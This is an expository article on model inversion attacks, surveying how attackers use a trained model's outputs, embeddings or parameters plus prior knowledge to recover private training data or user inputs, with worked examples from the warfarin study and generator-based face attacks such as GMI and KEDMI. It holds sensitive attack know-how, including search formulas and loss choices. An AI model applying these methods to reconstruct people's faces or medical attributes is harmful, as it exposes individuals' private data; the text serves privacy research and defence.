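# What an attacker must know, see or hold to invert a machine learning model: prior knowledge, outputs and internals

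## What model inversion is and what it recovers

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which the attacker uses a trained machine learning model to recover private data, either from the model's training set or from an input the model processed later. Hospitals, banks and social networks train models on sensitive records and then release the models or let customers query them, often assuming that this doesn't expose the records. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) traces the attack to 2014, when researchers inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

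### How a model turns an input into an answer

A *classifier* assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a person or a scan to a diagnosis. It is a function, f, with many adjustable values called *parameters*. During training, a procedure compares f's answers with the correct ones, measures the error as a single number, the *loss*, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, which gives the direction of the adjustment. Anyone who holds the parameters can also compute a gradient with respect to the input, and many attacks use it.

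A neural network computes f in layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and produces another. The vector at an intermediate layer is a *hidden representation* of the input, and it often holds more detail than the final answer needs. When a service releases such a vector, for instance to compare two faces or search a set of documents, the vector is usually called an *embedding*. The last layer produces one raw number per class, the *logits*. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The results, called *confidence scores*, are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become scores of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Some services return only the winning class, the *hard label*, so their users cannot tell a score of 0.66 from one of 0.99. A language model works in much the same way, except that its classes are the possible next words or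 word fragments.

A *graph neural network* handles data with links between the examples, such as people and their friendships. Each person is a node, and the *adjacency matrix* holds a one for every pair of nodes with a link and a zero for every other pair. Each node starts with a vector of its own attributes, and each layer replaces that vector with one computed from the vectors of the node's neighbours and usually its own. In the common graph convolutional network the rule is H′ = σ(ÂHW), where H stacks the current vectors, Â is a rescaled adjacency matrix in which every node also has a link to itself, W holds trained parameters and σ is a simple nonlinear function. One layer lets a node draw on its direct neighbours, two layers on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Some of the many designs that *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues,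 2026) brings under one formula are exceptions. Global attention, for example, lets a node draw on distant nodes in a single layer. In either case, the links affect every output. Nodes with a link between them mix much of the same information, so the model tends to give them similar confidence scores. The attacks in *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) use that similarity as evidence of a link.

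### The definition

*Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack formally. The attacker has a trained model f and *prior knowledge* K, which is everything they know before looking at the model. They try to use f and K to construct a reverse mapping that returns an estimate of the training data, or of sensitive characteristics that f represents. K may be empty in theory, but even the earliest attacks started with some knowledge, such as a patient's known attributes or the identity of the person to reconstruct. Researchers use the true data only after the attack, to score the result.

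For images, the attacker often carries this out as a search. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters. Inversion holds the parameters fixed and adjusts a candidate input x until f's output matches a chosen target y:

x* = arg min over x of [ L(f(x), y) + λR(x) ]

L measures the mismatch between the output and the target, R penalises implausible candidates, and λ weights that penalty. Without R the search tends to fail, because a classifier discards most of its input, and a vast number of images, many of them meaningless to the eye, produce the same confident output. The main alternative is to query f with many known inputs and train a second network to map the outputs back to the inputs. This takes more work at the start, but each later reconstruction needs only a single pass through the second network.

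Sources define model inversion differently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as the reconstruction of class representatives and adds that it cannot directly reconstruct the training data. RAND's *Input Extraction* uses the term for attacks that recover what users submit at prediction time. Zhou and colleagues include both, although their formal definition mainly covers training data. A claim that someone has inverted a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what they recovered.

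### What comes out

The classic model inversion attack recovers a typical member of a class. The attacker looks for an input that makes f fully confident of that class and gets something like an average of the features that distinguish it. According to *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), this average is not an actual training example, and for a class such as trucks it is at best a vague blend. Recovering such a blend threatens little privacy. The threat is greater with a face recogniser, because all the training images in a class show one person, so the attacker gets a blend of that person's photographs. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), a paper on data protection law, cites an experiment in which skilled crowdworkers used a reconstructed face to pick the person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020)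 also notes the unusual case of a class with only one training example, where the typical member is that example.

When a model is trained on tables of personal data, the attacker may already have most of a named person's record and want the one missing field. The attacks in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) query the model with each possible value of that field while keeping the other fields fixed. Because the model was trained on the true record, it should be more likely to predict the person's known outcome, and to do so confidently, when the field holds the true value.

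Recovering a particular training record is much harder. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on image models, and none reproduced the training set exactly. They also measured coverage, the share of training images that were the closest match to at least one reconstruction. One attack, which searches through an image generator, had 100 percent coverage on a set of celebrity faces with 1,000 training images, but only 38 percent with 20,000. Wen and colleagues take the general decline in coverage as a sign that current attacks capture broad features of the data more than individual images. Attacks that do recover specific records tend to need unusual conditions. NIST cites one in which the attacker already has every other record in the training set, and another that recovers records from the parameters of a two-class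 network.

When a model is trained on a graph, the private information may be the links between records. He and colleagues describe an attacker who picks two nodes in the training graph and tries to determine whether they are linked. The answer may expose a relationship in a social network, or the result of expensive laboratory work in a network of chemical interactions.

An attacker can also recover inputs that were never in the training set. For example, a user sends a photograph or a private document to a service, the service computes an embedding, and someone who obtains the embedding reconstructs the original. Hidden instructions to a language model can leak in a similar way through the text it generates. Attackers can also use explanations, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, distinguishes between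 reconstructing the data of people in the training set and reconstructing the data of the person behind the query. Deleting someone's record from the training set does not protect them in the second case.

### Neighbouring attacks

Several other privacy attacks use the same models and sometimes the same techniques. They differ in what the attacker observes and seeks.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | What the attacker seeks |
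|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | A trained model's outputs, hidden representations or parameters | Private data from training or from later inputs |
| Membership inference | The model's response to a record already in the attacker's hands | Whether that record was in the training set |
| Model stealing | Answers to many queries | A working copy of the model, or its parameters |
| Gradient inversion | Gradients that participants share during training | The examples behind those gradients |
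| Extraction of memorised text | Text sampled from a language model | Passages that the model memorised |

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a record was in the training data. Wen and colleagues describe it as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. An attacker with a perfect membership test could in principle reconstruct training images by testing every possible image, but there are far too many to test. Membership alone can still be harmful to reveal. For example, if the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis.

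Model stealing threatens the owner's property more than the privacy of the people in the training data. But it can be a first step toward model inversion, because an attacker who cannot see inside the target may train a *surrogate model* that imitates it and compute gradients through the surrogate.

Whether gradient inversion counts as model inversion is partly a matter of convention. In federated learning, several parties train one model together by sharing gradients or similar updates instead of raw data. An attacker who sees a gradient searches for an input that would have produced it. Zhou and colleagues exclude this attack from model inversion because its defining evidence comes from the training process rather than the finished model, whereas Wen and colleagues include such an attack in the same benchmark as other inversion attacks. Surveys also disagree about whether extracting memorised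 text counts. Fang and colleagues include attacks that induce a generative model to output its training data. Zhou and colleagues treat sampling memorised strings as an adjacent problem, since the attacker has no observed signal to invert. The narrower definition works better for comparing attackers' assumptions, because sampling depends largely on what the model memorised, while inversion depends heavily on the signal and the attacker's prior knowledge.

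### How prior knowledge and output combine

An invented example shows the two acting together. An attacker wants to know whether a patient has a certain condition. From statistics about similar people, they start with a probability of 0.3. A clinic's model then returns a detailed output that has a probability of 0.8 if the patient has the condition and 0.2 if not. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability:

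P(yes | output) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the clinic releases a coarser output, which has a probability of 0.6 if the answer is yes and 0.4 if it is no, the attacker's probability for "yes" becomes 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39. The coarser output makes the attacker less sure of "no" but, unlike the detailed output, doesn't change their best guess from "no" to "yes".

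A second attacker who knows more, perhaps from seeing the patient's prescriptions, might start at 0.6. With the coarser output, they finish at 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69, which is higher than the first attacker reached with the detailed output. But the model's output raised the second attacker's certainty by only 9 percentage points, compared with 33 for the first, so final certainty alone does not show how much the model leaked.

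Fang and colleagues write the early attribute attack in a similar form. The attacker lists the complete records that fit the known attributes and produce the known output, adds up their probabilities for each value of the missing attribute, and picks the value with the largest total. There are too many possible images to list, so attacks on images search instead, and the penalty R in the formula above takes the place of the prior.

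### Two attacks that both recover faces

A face reported as recovered may not look like the person, because success is usually judged by a classifier. Researchers train a second classifier on the same private photographs as the model under attack, and count a reconstruction as a success if that classifier identifies the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these successes do not resemble the target. In that study, a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 2.0, compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. None of the 27 attack set-ups reached 80 percent on this test, though several had conventional scores above 90 percent, and one fell from 91 percent to 28 percent. Gemini's own errors are unlikely to explain a gap that size, since on pairs of real photographs it accepted 94 percent of the true matches and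 only about 4 percent of the false ones.

Published figures can also understate leakage. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made simple changes to adapt the attacks to each model, which raised the leakage rate on one face dataset by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Their finding that researchers often run the attack below its full strength is compatible with Ho and colleagues' finding that the usual test miscounts the images an attack produces.

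Attacks on classifiers and attacks on embeddings would cause different harms even if both could be measured perfectly. An attack on a classifier produces a likeness of someone in the training set, and it does most damage if a human can recognise the face. *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack on face-recognition embeddings, which could allow impersonation because an image rebuilt from one system's embedding might pass as the same person on another system. Only that second system has to accept the image, so a test of whether people recognise the face could understate the danger. This attack also threatens anyone whose embedding the attacker obtains, even if their photograph was never in a training set, and they cannot replace their face as they would a stolen password.

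## The taxonomy of assumptions and how attackers are ordered

An attacker who steals a face embedding and one who queries a face classifier may both end up with a picture of a face, but they start with different things. Comparing their attacks requires a list of what each attacker had at the start and a rule for deciding when one had more than the other. The survey by Zhou and colleagues provides most of the list. The rule is based on the fact that a better-equipped attacker can ignore whatever extra it has, and it leaves many pairs of attackers unranked.

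### The definition and its three factors

In symbols, with g for the attack, X for the private data and X̂ for the attacker's estimate, the definition of model inversion is:

g(f, K) = X̂

The attacker wants X̂ to be as close to X as possible, but can't measure the distance without X. They therefore minimise a substitute, such as the mismatch between f's output and a chosen target, or the error on public records whose outputs they can observe. An attack can make this substitute very small and still produce an X̂ that is far from X.

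Zhou and colleagues name three factors that shape the result: the method, the content of K and the access to f.

The method depends on the kind of data. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient and make one pixel slightly darker. A word in a text or a link in a graph, such as a friendship, is either present or absent, so many attacks on text and graphs search over fractional values and convert the result to whole words or links at the end.

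K can hold two kinds of information. Most attackers in the literature know only what kind of data the model was trained on and collect similar records themselves, for example by downloading faces from the internet. Others have information about the private record itself, such as a blurred copy of the photograph or its background pixels.

Access to f is either white-box or black-box. Zhou and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees full confidence scores, only the hard label, or a hidden representation.

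In the limiting case K is empty and the attacker has only f. The warfarin attack relied on the patient's other attributes, so it doesn't fit this case, although Zhou and colleagues attribute the case to the pioneering studies. The early attack on face classifiers, which searches over pixels, comes closer, and Wen and colleagues' *SoK* lists it among the attacks that need no data. Its attacker must still know which class represents the victim and what image format the model accepts. A later version also penalises images whose neighbouring pixels differ too much, which builds in the knowledge that natural images are mostly smooth. "K is empty" is best read as "the attacker has no records", since an attacker who knew nothing could not recognise a face that the search produced.

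### Assumptions and techniques

Zhou and colleagues also give six principles for making an attack stronger. Most combine something the attacker must have with something the attacker does, and the table separates the two.

| Principle | What the attacker must have | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Improve query strategies | Permission to send enough queries, one after another | Chooses each query in the light of earlier replies |
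| Leverage model internals | Parameters or intermediate vectors | Follows gradients or matches the vectors |
| Exploit output probabilities | Confidence scores | Ranks candidates by score |
| Use more prior knowledge | Statistics, facts about the domain, or records | Narrows the search |
| Add generative models | A generator, or the data and computing power to train one | Searches only among images that the generator can produce |
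| Transfer pre-trained models | A model of similar data | Starts from that model, or adapts it to the target's outputs |

The middle column lists assumptions and the right-hand column lists techniques. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that an attacker reads a new paper but gains no data, computing power or access. Anything the attacker can now do that they couldn't do before is technique, and anything still out of reach depends on an assumption. The distinction matters because a defender can withhold scores or keep parameters secret but cannot stop attackers from learning a published algorithm.

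By this test, prior knowledge is almost purely an assumption. Internals and output probabilities are assumptions about access that leave the technique open. Query strategy is mostly technique, but it also depends on how many queries the attacker can make, as the table's middle column shows. Zhou and colleagues describe two attacks that need only hard labels. BREP-MI probes many points around each candidate to find where the label changes, and repeats this for every new victim. LOKT uses its queries to train a surrogate model, then attacks the surrogate for any number of victims. A cap on queries could therefore stop one attack and not the other, although both rely on the same kind of output.

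A change of loss function looks like pure technique, but it can also bring in an assumption. An attack called PLG-MI uses this loss, where l_c is the logit of the target class c:

−l_c + (the largest logit of any other class)

One attack minimises a loss equal to the largest other logit minus the target's logit. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can compute this loss, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the largest other score to the target's score. With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first class as the target, the loss is −1.0, and the logarithm of 0.24/0.66 gives about the same value. Another attack, LOMMA, maximises the target's logit, l_c, alone. Scores do not reveal l_c, since logits of 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1 would produce the same scores as 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Both attacks were designed for white-box attackers, who can read the logits directly and so can compute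 either loss. On a service that returns only scores, an attacker could still use the first loss to compare candidates, but not LOMMA's.

### Whether a public face generator is knowledge or method

Many attacks on images search through a generator G, a model that turns a vector of random numbers z into a realistic picture. Instead of adjusting pixels, the attacker adjusts z:

z* = arg min over z of L(f(G(z)), y)

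and keeps G(z*) as the reconstruction. Fang and colleagues treat G as prior information that the attacker must acquire before the attack. Zhou and colleagues treat it as part of the reconstruction mechanism and list the public images separately, as an auxiliary resource.

Each view is right about part of the generator. Suppose the attacker keeps the search procedure but replaces the face generator with one that produces only dogs. The method has not changed, yet the attack can no longer return a human face, so what G learned from its training images is knowledge. Now suppose the attacker keeps the face generator and replaces gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best-scoring old ones. The attacker knows no more about faces than before, so the search is method. (The genetic algorithm does relax the access assumption, because it needs only scores.)

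Results from Wen and colleagues suggest how much prior knowledge can help an attacker. They compared two white-box attacks that minimise the same classification loss, one over pixels and the other over the input of a generator trained on auxiliary faces. Against a model trained on 20,000 images of celebrities, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of reconstructions is from the real images as a group, was 337 for the first attack and 93 for the second. The comparison cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of method, because the second attacker gained both the auxiliary faces and the restricted search. Running one search procedure with several generators, each trained on images less like the private ones than the last, would come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge.

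The attack still assumes access to similar images, even if they are public. This assumption is easy to meet for faces, but an attacker who wants to reconstruct scans of a rare disease may find few similar images to download.

Some generators also contain information from the target model. The KEDMI attack passes public images through f and uses the resulting scores to train its generator. PPDG-MI goes further and repeatedly retrains the generator on its own most stable reconstructions. Prior knowledge means what the attacker held before observing f, so only the original public images and any ready-made generator belong in K. An estimate of how well such an attacker would do without the model must therefore use the generator as it was before f contributed to it. Using the adapted generator would make the model appear to leak less than it did.

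### Whether a released embedding is an output or an internal

A model that takes a photograph x can be split into two steps, f(x) = b(a(x)), where a turns x into an embedding v and b turns v into an answer. If a company returns only the answer, v is internal, but if it releases v, then a is the model under attack and v is its output. The numbers in v are the same in both cases and carry the same information about x, so whether v counts as internal or as output depends only on what the company releases.

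Zhou and colleagues count an exposed embedding as black-box access, and so does *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025), a study of face login systems that transform embeddings before storing them. Its attacker has a public set of face images and can query the model, which returns transformed embeddings. The study also assumes that the entire login database leaks, including each enrolled user's transformed embedding and the helper value used to check logins, but not data that exist only briefly while someone logs in. The queries let the attacker learn how photographs are converted into transformed embeddings, and the leak supplies the victim's transformed embedding. These assumptions are separate, because a company might prevent the first by limiting queries and the second by improving database security.

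In split inference, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting vector v to a server, which runs the rest. Zhou and colleagues describe three attackers who all see the same v but have different access to the phone's part of the model. The white-box attacker has that part and searches for an input that reproduces v. The black-box attacker can only query it, and trains a second network on the resulting pairs of inputs and vectors. The third attacker can't query it and first has to build an approximation of it. On graphs, an attack called MNEMON works from released node embeddings without any access to the model that produced them.

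Hidden representations don't fit neatly as a third kind of black-box access beside scores and labels. The taxonomy should record three things separately for each attacker: what signal about the victim they hold, whether they can query the model, and whether they have its parameters. A released embedding then counts as an output, and an attacker who holds one may or may not have query access or the parameters.

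### Ranking attackers

Attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if A has, or can work out, everything that B has in prior knowledge and access. For example, an attacker who sees all the scores also knows the hard label, and one who has the architecture and parameters can compute the scores for any input. A can run B's attack, so for the same goal and computing power, A's best possible result is at least as good as B's. Wen and colleagues observe that published black-box attacks carry over easily to a white-box attacker, while the reverse is not straightforward.

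This gives a partial order, meaning that some pairs of attackers have no ranking. For example, take three kinds of knowledge that an attacker either has or lacks: the victim's other attributes (a), public data that resembles the private data (p), and some of the other private records (r). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible attackers, from the one who has none of these to the one who has all three, and so 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs to compare.

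In a ranked pair, each kind of knowledge belongs to both attackers, to neither, or to the stronger one only. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. In 8 of them the stronger attacker has nothing extra, so the two attackers are really the same one. The other 19 are the ranked pairs, which leaves 9 unranked:

- a and p, a and r, p and r
- ap and ar, ap and pr, ar and pr
- a and pr, p and ar, r and ap

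The last three pairs show why attackers can't be ranked by counting their assumptions. An attacker with public data and some private records has two kinds of knowledge, but isn't necessarily stronger than one who knows only the victim's other attributes. If those attributes nearly determine the missing one, the second attacker may do far better. He et al. use a scheme of this kind for their eight attackers on graphs.

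Describing attackers in more detail is more accurate, but a smaller share of pairs can then be ranked. With n kinds of knowledge, there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ ranked pairs. That is 65 of 120 pairs for four kinds and 211 of 496 for five. Access can be added as three ordered levels: labels, scores and parameters. Combined with the original three kinds of knowledge, these give 24 attackers and 276 pairs, exactly half of which are ranked. (There are 6 ways to choose a level and an equal or higher one, so the count is 6 × 27 − 24 = 138.)

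A real data release produced an unranked pair of this kind. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records based on about 166,000 births in 2014. *Attaxonomy*, a taxonomy of privacy attacks (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024), considers three possible attackers, all of whom could see the release and the ministry's published birth statistics. A health organisation would have complete records for its own members and might want to reconstruct everyone else's. A chain of baby shops might know its customers' birth dates and the babies' sex from purchases, and want to know how many children each mother had. A curious neighbour would have no records. The first two attackers rank above the neighbour, but neither ranks above the other, because the organisation has full records for some people and the chain has partial records for different people. The organisation would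 clearly have more only if all the chain's customers were its members.

Protection against a stronger attacker also extends to a weaker one. Cummings and colleagues compare an attacker who knows every record in a dataset except one with an attacker who knows only the distribution the records came from. They prove that a limit on how well the first can reconstruct a record implies a limit for the second. They also give a counterexample to the converse, so passing a test against the weaker attacker does not guarantee protection against the stronger one.

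#### Where the ranking can mislead

The ranking is based on the best attack available to each attacker, and published attacks may fall well short of that. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the white-box attacker with a face generator has at least as much access and data as the black-box attacker who trains a network to turn outputs back into images. On the celebrity model with 20,000 training images, the white-box attack did far better on Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, scoring 93 against 358. But it did worse on structural similarity, which compares each reconstruction with the nearest training image and where higher is better, scoring 0.16 against 0.33. The order still holds, because the white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack as well. The result of any one attack is therefore only a lower bound on what such an attacker can achieve.

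The same caution applies to attackers with partial access, such as someone who can query a model's early layers and has the parameters of the later ones. Wen and colleagues argue that results for pure black-box and full white-box access bound what this attacker can do. This is true of the best possible attacks when the attackers have equal data, but the scores of one particular black-box attack and one particular white-box attack need not bound the score of an attack with partial access.

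Recording an assumption as yes or no also leaves out how much data the attacker has. Wen and colleagues distinguish data from the same distribution as the private set, such as other images of the same person, from data that are only similar, such as images of other people's faces. Depending on the goal, ten images of the right person may help less than a million images of strangers, even though the first kind of data sounds stronger. Cummings and colleagues face the same difficulty when they list general knowledge about a population roughly from strongest to weakest. They place random samples from the true distribution above a description of an approximate one, but concede that such an order may not always be well defined. For example, an attacker with three true samples could easily be worse off than one with a close and complete approximation.

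Finally, the order doesn't show how much stronger one attacker is than another. An attacker with hard labels ranks below one with parameters, but may be nearly as strong if they can train a good surrogate model. Extra knowledge can also be redundant, as hard labels are to an attacker who already sees the scores.

### Where other taxonomies divide attackers differently

Other taxonomies use the same words for different attackers. One such attacker has a model's architecture and parameters but none of its training data, which is usually the case for someone who downloads a released model.

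| Taxonomy | What it sorts attacks by | Name for this attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Data domain, content of K, access to f | White-box |
| Fang and colleagues | Access, data type and learning task, then technique | White-box |
| *SoK* | Training type, model access, dataset access | White-box |
| NIST | Stage of learning, goal, capabilities, knowledge | Gray-box |
| Cummings and colleagues | Who sets up the attack, who carries it out, who judges it | Black-box |

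NIST defines a "white-box" attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, because it wants to test systems against the worst case. This definition suits attacks that try to fool a model, but in model inversion it leaves the attacker nothing to recover. NIST's own section on membership inference uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows only the architecture and parameters. Cummings and colleagues define the terms differently because they study the whole training procedure, whose output is the final model. Their black-box attacker sees the final parameters, their white-box attacker also sees the gradients during training, and an attacker who can only send queries has "query access". A claim that a defence works against black-box attackers therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

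Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Wen and colleagues make the type of access part of K, together with the attacker's data and whether the training set was fixed or changed over time. Their K is never empty because it always includes an entry for access. The scheme has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells, and their ten attacks occupy seven. One of the five empty cells is for an attacker with black-box access, a fixed training set and no data, and they note that attackers without the model's internals tend to rely on similar data instead. Such an attack may still be possible. Zhou and colleagues describe GINVER, an attack on split inference whose black-box version needs queries but no auxiliary data, although it recovers later inputs rather than the training set. The distinction between fixed and changing training sets is useful because it covers something a description of a single model f leaves out: an attacker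 who sees a model before and after an update can compare the two sets of outputs to reconstruct the new records.

Some surveys sort attacks mainly by technique. *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) groups them into gradient inversion, attacks based on generative models and attacks based on optimisation. These groups overlap, because an attack that searches through a generator usually uses optimisation too. Wen and colleagues put a gradient inversion attack and several generator-based attacks under optimisation. Fang and colleagues break down attacks on images much more finely, by generator, starting point, loss function and search algorithm. This detail helps someone build or reproduce an attack, but someone judging a risk first needs to know what the attacker had. Dibbo's 2023 systematisation is the main earlier taxonomy devoted to model inversion. Zhou and colleagues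 describe it as covering several dimensions, while Fang and colleagues note that it deals mostly with early attacks on tables and images.

NIST separates what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do, a distinction missing from the definition with f and K. It lists six capabilities: control over training data, the model, test data, labels and source code, and the ability to send queries. Only queries matter for an attacker who arrives after training and leaves the model unchanged. But an attacker who can insert training records may help determine f. Fang and colleagues describe an attack on linear regression in which the attacker first estimates the model's coefficients, then adds records that weaken the influence of the ordinary attributes. The retrained model depends much more heavily on the sensitive attribute, so the attacker can infer it without knowing the victim's other attributes,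 which the warfarin attack required. Control over training thus replaces prior knowledge in this attack. A full description of an attacker should therefore also state whether they could influence training. An attacker who can do so cannot be ranked against one who cannot but knows more about the victim.

NIST also lists attribute inference separately from model inversion. Researchers first used the term "model inversion" for recovering a patient's genetic marker, which is attribute inference under NIST's definitions.

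The taxonomy of Cummings and colleagues is the only one of these with a separate role for the person who judges the attack. That person chooses a measure of success and a baseline attacker, usually someone with the same prior knowledge but no access to the model or release. The three attackers in the Israeli example each have their own baseline. The health organisation's guesses about other people's births must be better than guesses based on its members' records and the published statistics, and the neighbour's must be better than guesses based on the statistics alone.

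## Prior knowledge: known attributes, public data and image generators

In the Israeli example, the health organisation held complete records for some families, while the neighbour had only published statistics. Attackers of trained models differ as widely in what they know beforehand. The table lists the main kinds of prior knowledge, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the attacker has | Example | How it helps |
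|---|---|---|
| A class name or identity | One output of a face classifier stands for a named employee | Gives the search a target |
| Rules of the domain | Neighbouring pixels are usually similar; a gene has three possible variants | Rules out impossible or unlikely candidates |
| Public data from a similar source | Photographs of strangers | Shows what such data generally look like |
| A pre-trained generator | A published model that produces faces | Does the same without data collection or training |
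| Attributes of the victim | A patient's age, height and drug dose | Excludes records that don't fit the victim |
| A damaged copy of the record | A blurred or partly masked photograph | Leaves only the missing detail to recover |
| Part of the private data | Some of the training photographs | Matches the rest closely and may contain the answer |

The order is only rough. Public data can be more useful than a ready-made generator to an attacker who has many public photographs and enough computing power to train a generator, but an attacker with a single graphics card would probably prefer the ready-made one. For graphs, the equivalent of public data is an unrelated graph, and the equivalent of partial private data is a known part of the private graph.

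The image attacks described below use the target model's parameters unless stated otherwise. Their success rates come from a second classifier, a measure that Ho and colleagues found overstates success, so the rates are more useful for comparing attacks within an experiment than for estimating how many people an attacker could expose.

### Known attributes: the warfarin study

Warfarin prevents strokes but causes bleeding if the dose is too high, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain much of the difference, so researchers have published models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, weight and other details. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an attacker could work backwards from the dose to the genes.

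The model was a linear regression trained on 2,644 patients, with another 853 set aside for comparison. The attacker could query the model and knew the patient's actual stable dose, as well as how common each attribute value was among the patients and how large the model's errors tended to be, which medical studies often publish. In one version, the attacker also knew the patient's age, race, height and weight, and in another, everything except the two genes.

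The attacker scores each possible genotype t and picks the highest, as in the attribute attack described earlier, but also allows for errors in the model's predictions:

score(t) = sum, over all records x that have genotype t and match the known attributes, of π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

Here y is the patient's actual dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of that dose when the model predicts f(x), and each p is the frequency of one attribute value. The attacker knows how common each value is but not how often values occur together, so the attack multiplies the frequencies as if the attributes were independent. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can perform poorly when the separate frequencies give little information about the combinations.

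Suppose a patient takes 22 mg a week (all numbers here are invented). Given the patient's other details, the model predicts 20 mg for genotype A/A, 30 mg for A/G and 42 mg for G/G, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The relative weights for errors of 2, 8 and 20 mg are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.14. If the genotypes have frequencies of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34, their probabilities become 0.49, 0.43 and 0.08. The attacker's best guess changes from A/G, the most common genotype, to A/A, but is still far from certain.

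For VKORC1, always guessing the most common genotype would be right for 36 percent of patients. The attack raised this by up to 22 percentage points, to about 58 percent. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a model directly on the patients' records to predict the genotype, which gives a rough estimate of the best accuracy possible with this kind of model. It beat the attack by only about 5 points. For CYP2C9, the attacker had the same knowledge and access, but neither the attack nor the directly trained model improved on guessing the most common genotype, which was right 75 percent of the time.

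The attack was only about 3 points more accurate for patients in the training set than for those outside it, so most of the gain came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose. An attacker could also use the model to exploit that relationship against a patient who never contributed data. The 36 percent baseline ignores what the attacker knew about the individual patient, so comparing the attack with it can overstate what the model added.

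### Why searching over pixels fails on deep networks

A 64-by-64-pixel colour photograph contains 12,288 numbers, far too many for the warfarin attacker's method of trying every value. In 2015, a gradient search over pixels produced blurry faces from small networks. On deep networks, the same search tends to produce noise that the network assigns to the right person with high confidence.

A classifier discards much of its input, so many meaningless images score as well as a real photograph would. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) points out that a face classifier needs just enough features to separate one person from the others. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to give noise a low score, so a search that starts from arbitrary pixels is much more likely to end in noise than in a face.

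### GMI and the use of a generator

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *The Secret Revealer* with the generative model inversion attack (GMI). It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator G and a discriminator D train against each other on public images. G turns a random input z, called the latent code, into an image, and D scores how real an image looks. The public images don't need labels and don't have to show the victim. Zhang and colleagues also reward G for making images that produce different activations in the target model's inner layers, since otherwise the attacker could not use the target to guide the search.

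The attacker then keeps both networks fixed and looks for the best latent code:

z* = arg min over z of [ −D(G(z)) − λ log f_y(G(z)) ]

The first term is small when the discriminator scores the image as realistic. In the second, f_y is the target's confidence score for the victim's class y, so the term is small when that score is high. The weight λ, which Zhang and colleagues set to 100, here multiplies the second term rather than the first. They run 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keep the result with the highest confidence score for y.

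GMI was tested on three face classifiers trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset. The attacker had photographs of other people from the same dataset. GMI's success rate was 28, 44 and 46 percent on the three classifiers, compared with 0 percent for pixel search. Images made from the public data without using the target model also scored 0 percent, so a realistic face was not enough.

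Zhang and colleagues then gave the attacker a damaged photograph of the victim. These are the success rates on the strongest of the three classifiers:

| Damaged copy | Pixel search | Public data and the copy, without the target model | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Blurred photograph | 1% | 6% | 51% |
| Photograph with the identifying features masked | 11% | 20% | 64% |
| Photograph with the centre of the face masked | 12% | 34% | 82% |

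A damaged copy raised GMI's success from 46 to as much as 82 percent, but it raised the success of guessing without the target model almost as much. The gap between the last two columns, which reflects what the target model adds, stays between 44 and 48 points.

### KEDMI and PLG-MI: training the generator with the target's help

GMI's generator learns mainly what faces look like in general. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2021) introduced KEDMI, which adapts the generator to the private data by training it with the target's scores for public photographs. The target might score a stranger's photograph as 60 percent person 12 and 20 percent person 340, which suggests that the stranger shares features with both. The discriminator has to both separate real images from generated ones and predict these scores, which pushes the generator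 to keep the features that the target uses.

KEDMI also changes the search. GMI searches for one latent code per victim, whereas KEDMI searches for the mean and spread of a distribution of codes that should all produce the victim. On three face classifiers trained on CelebA, KEDMI raised success from 21–32 percent to 72–81 percent. Chen and colleagues also tested the changes separately on the weakest of these classifiers, which used a network design called VGG16. Adding the target's scores alone raised success from 21 to 35 percent, and changing the search alone raised it to 47 percent. Much of KEDMI's advantage therefore came from the new search rather than from training the generator with the target's scores.

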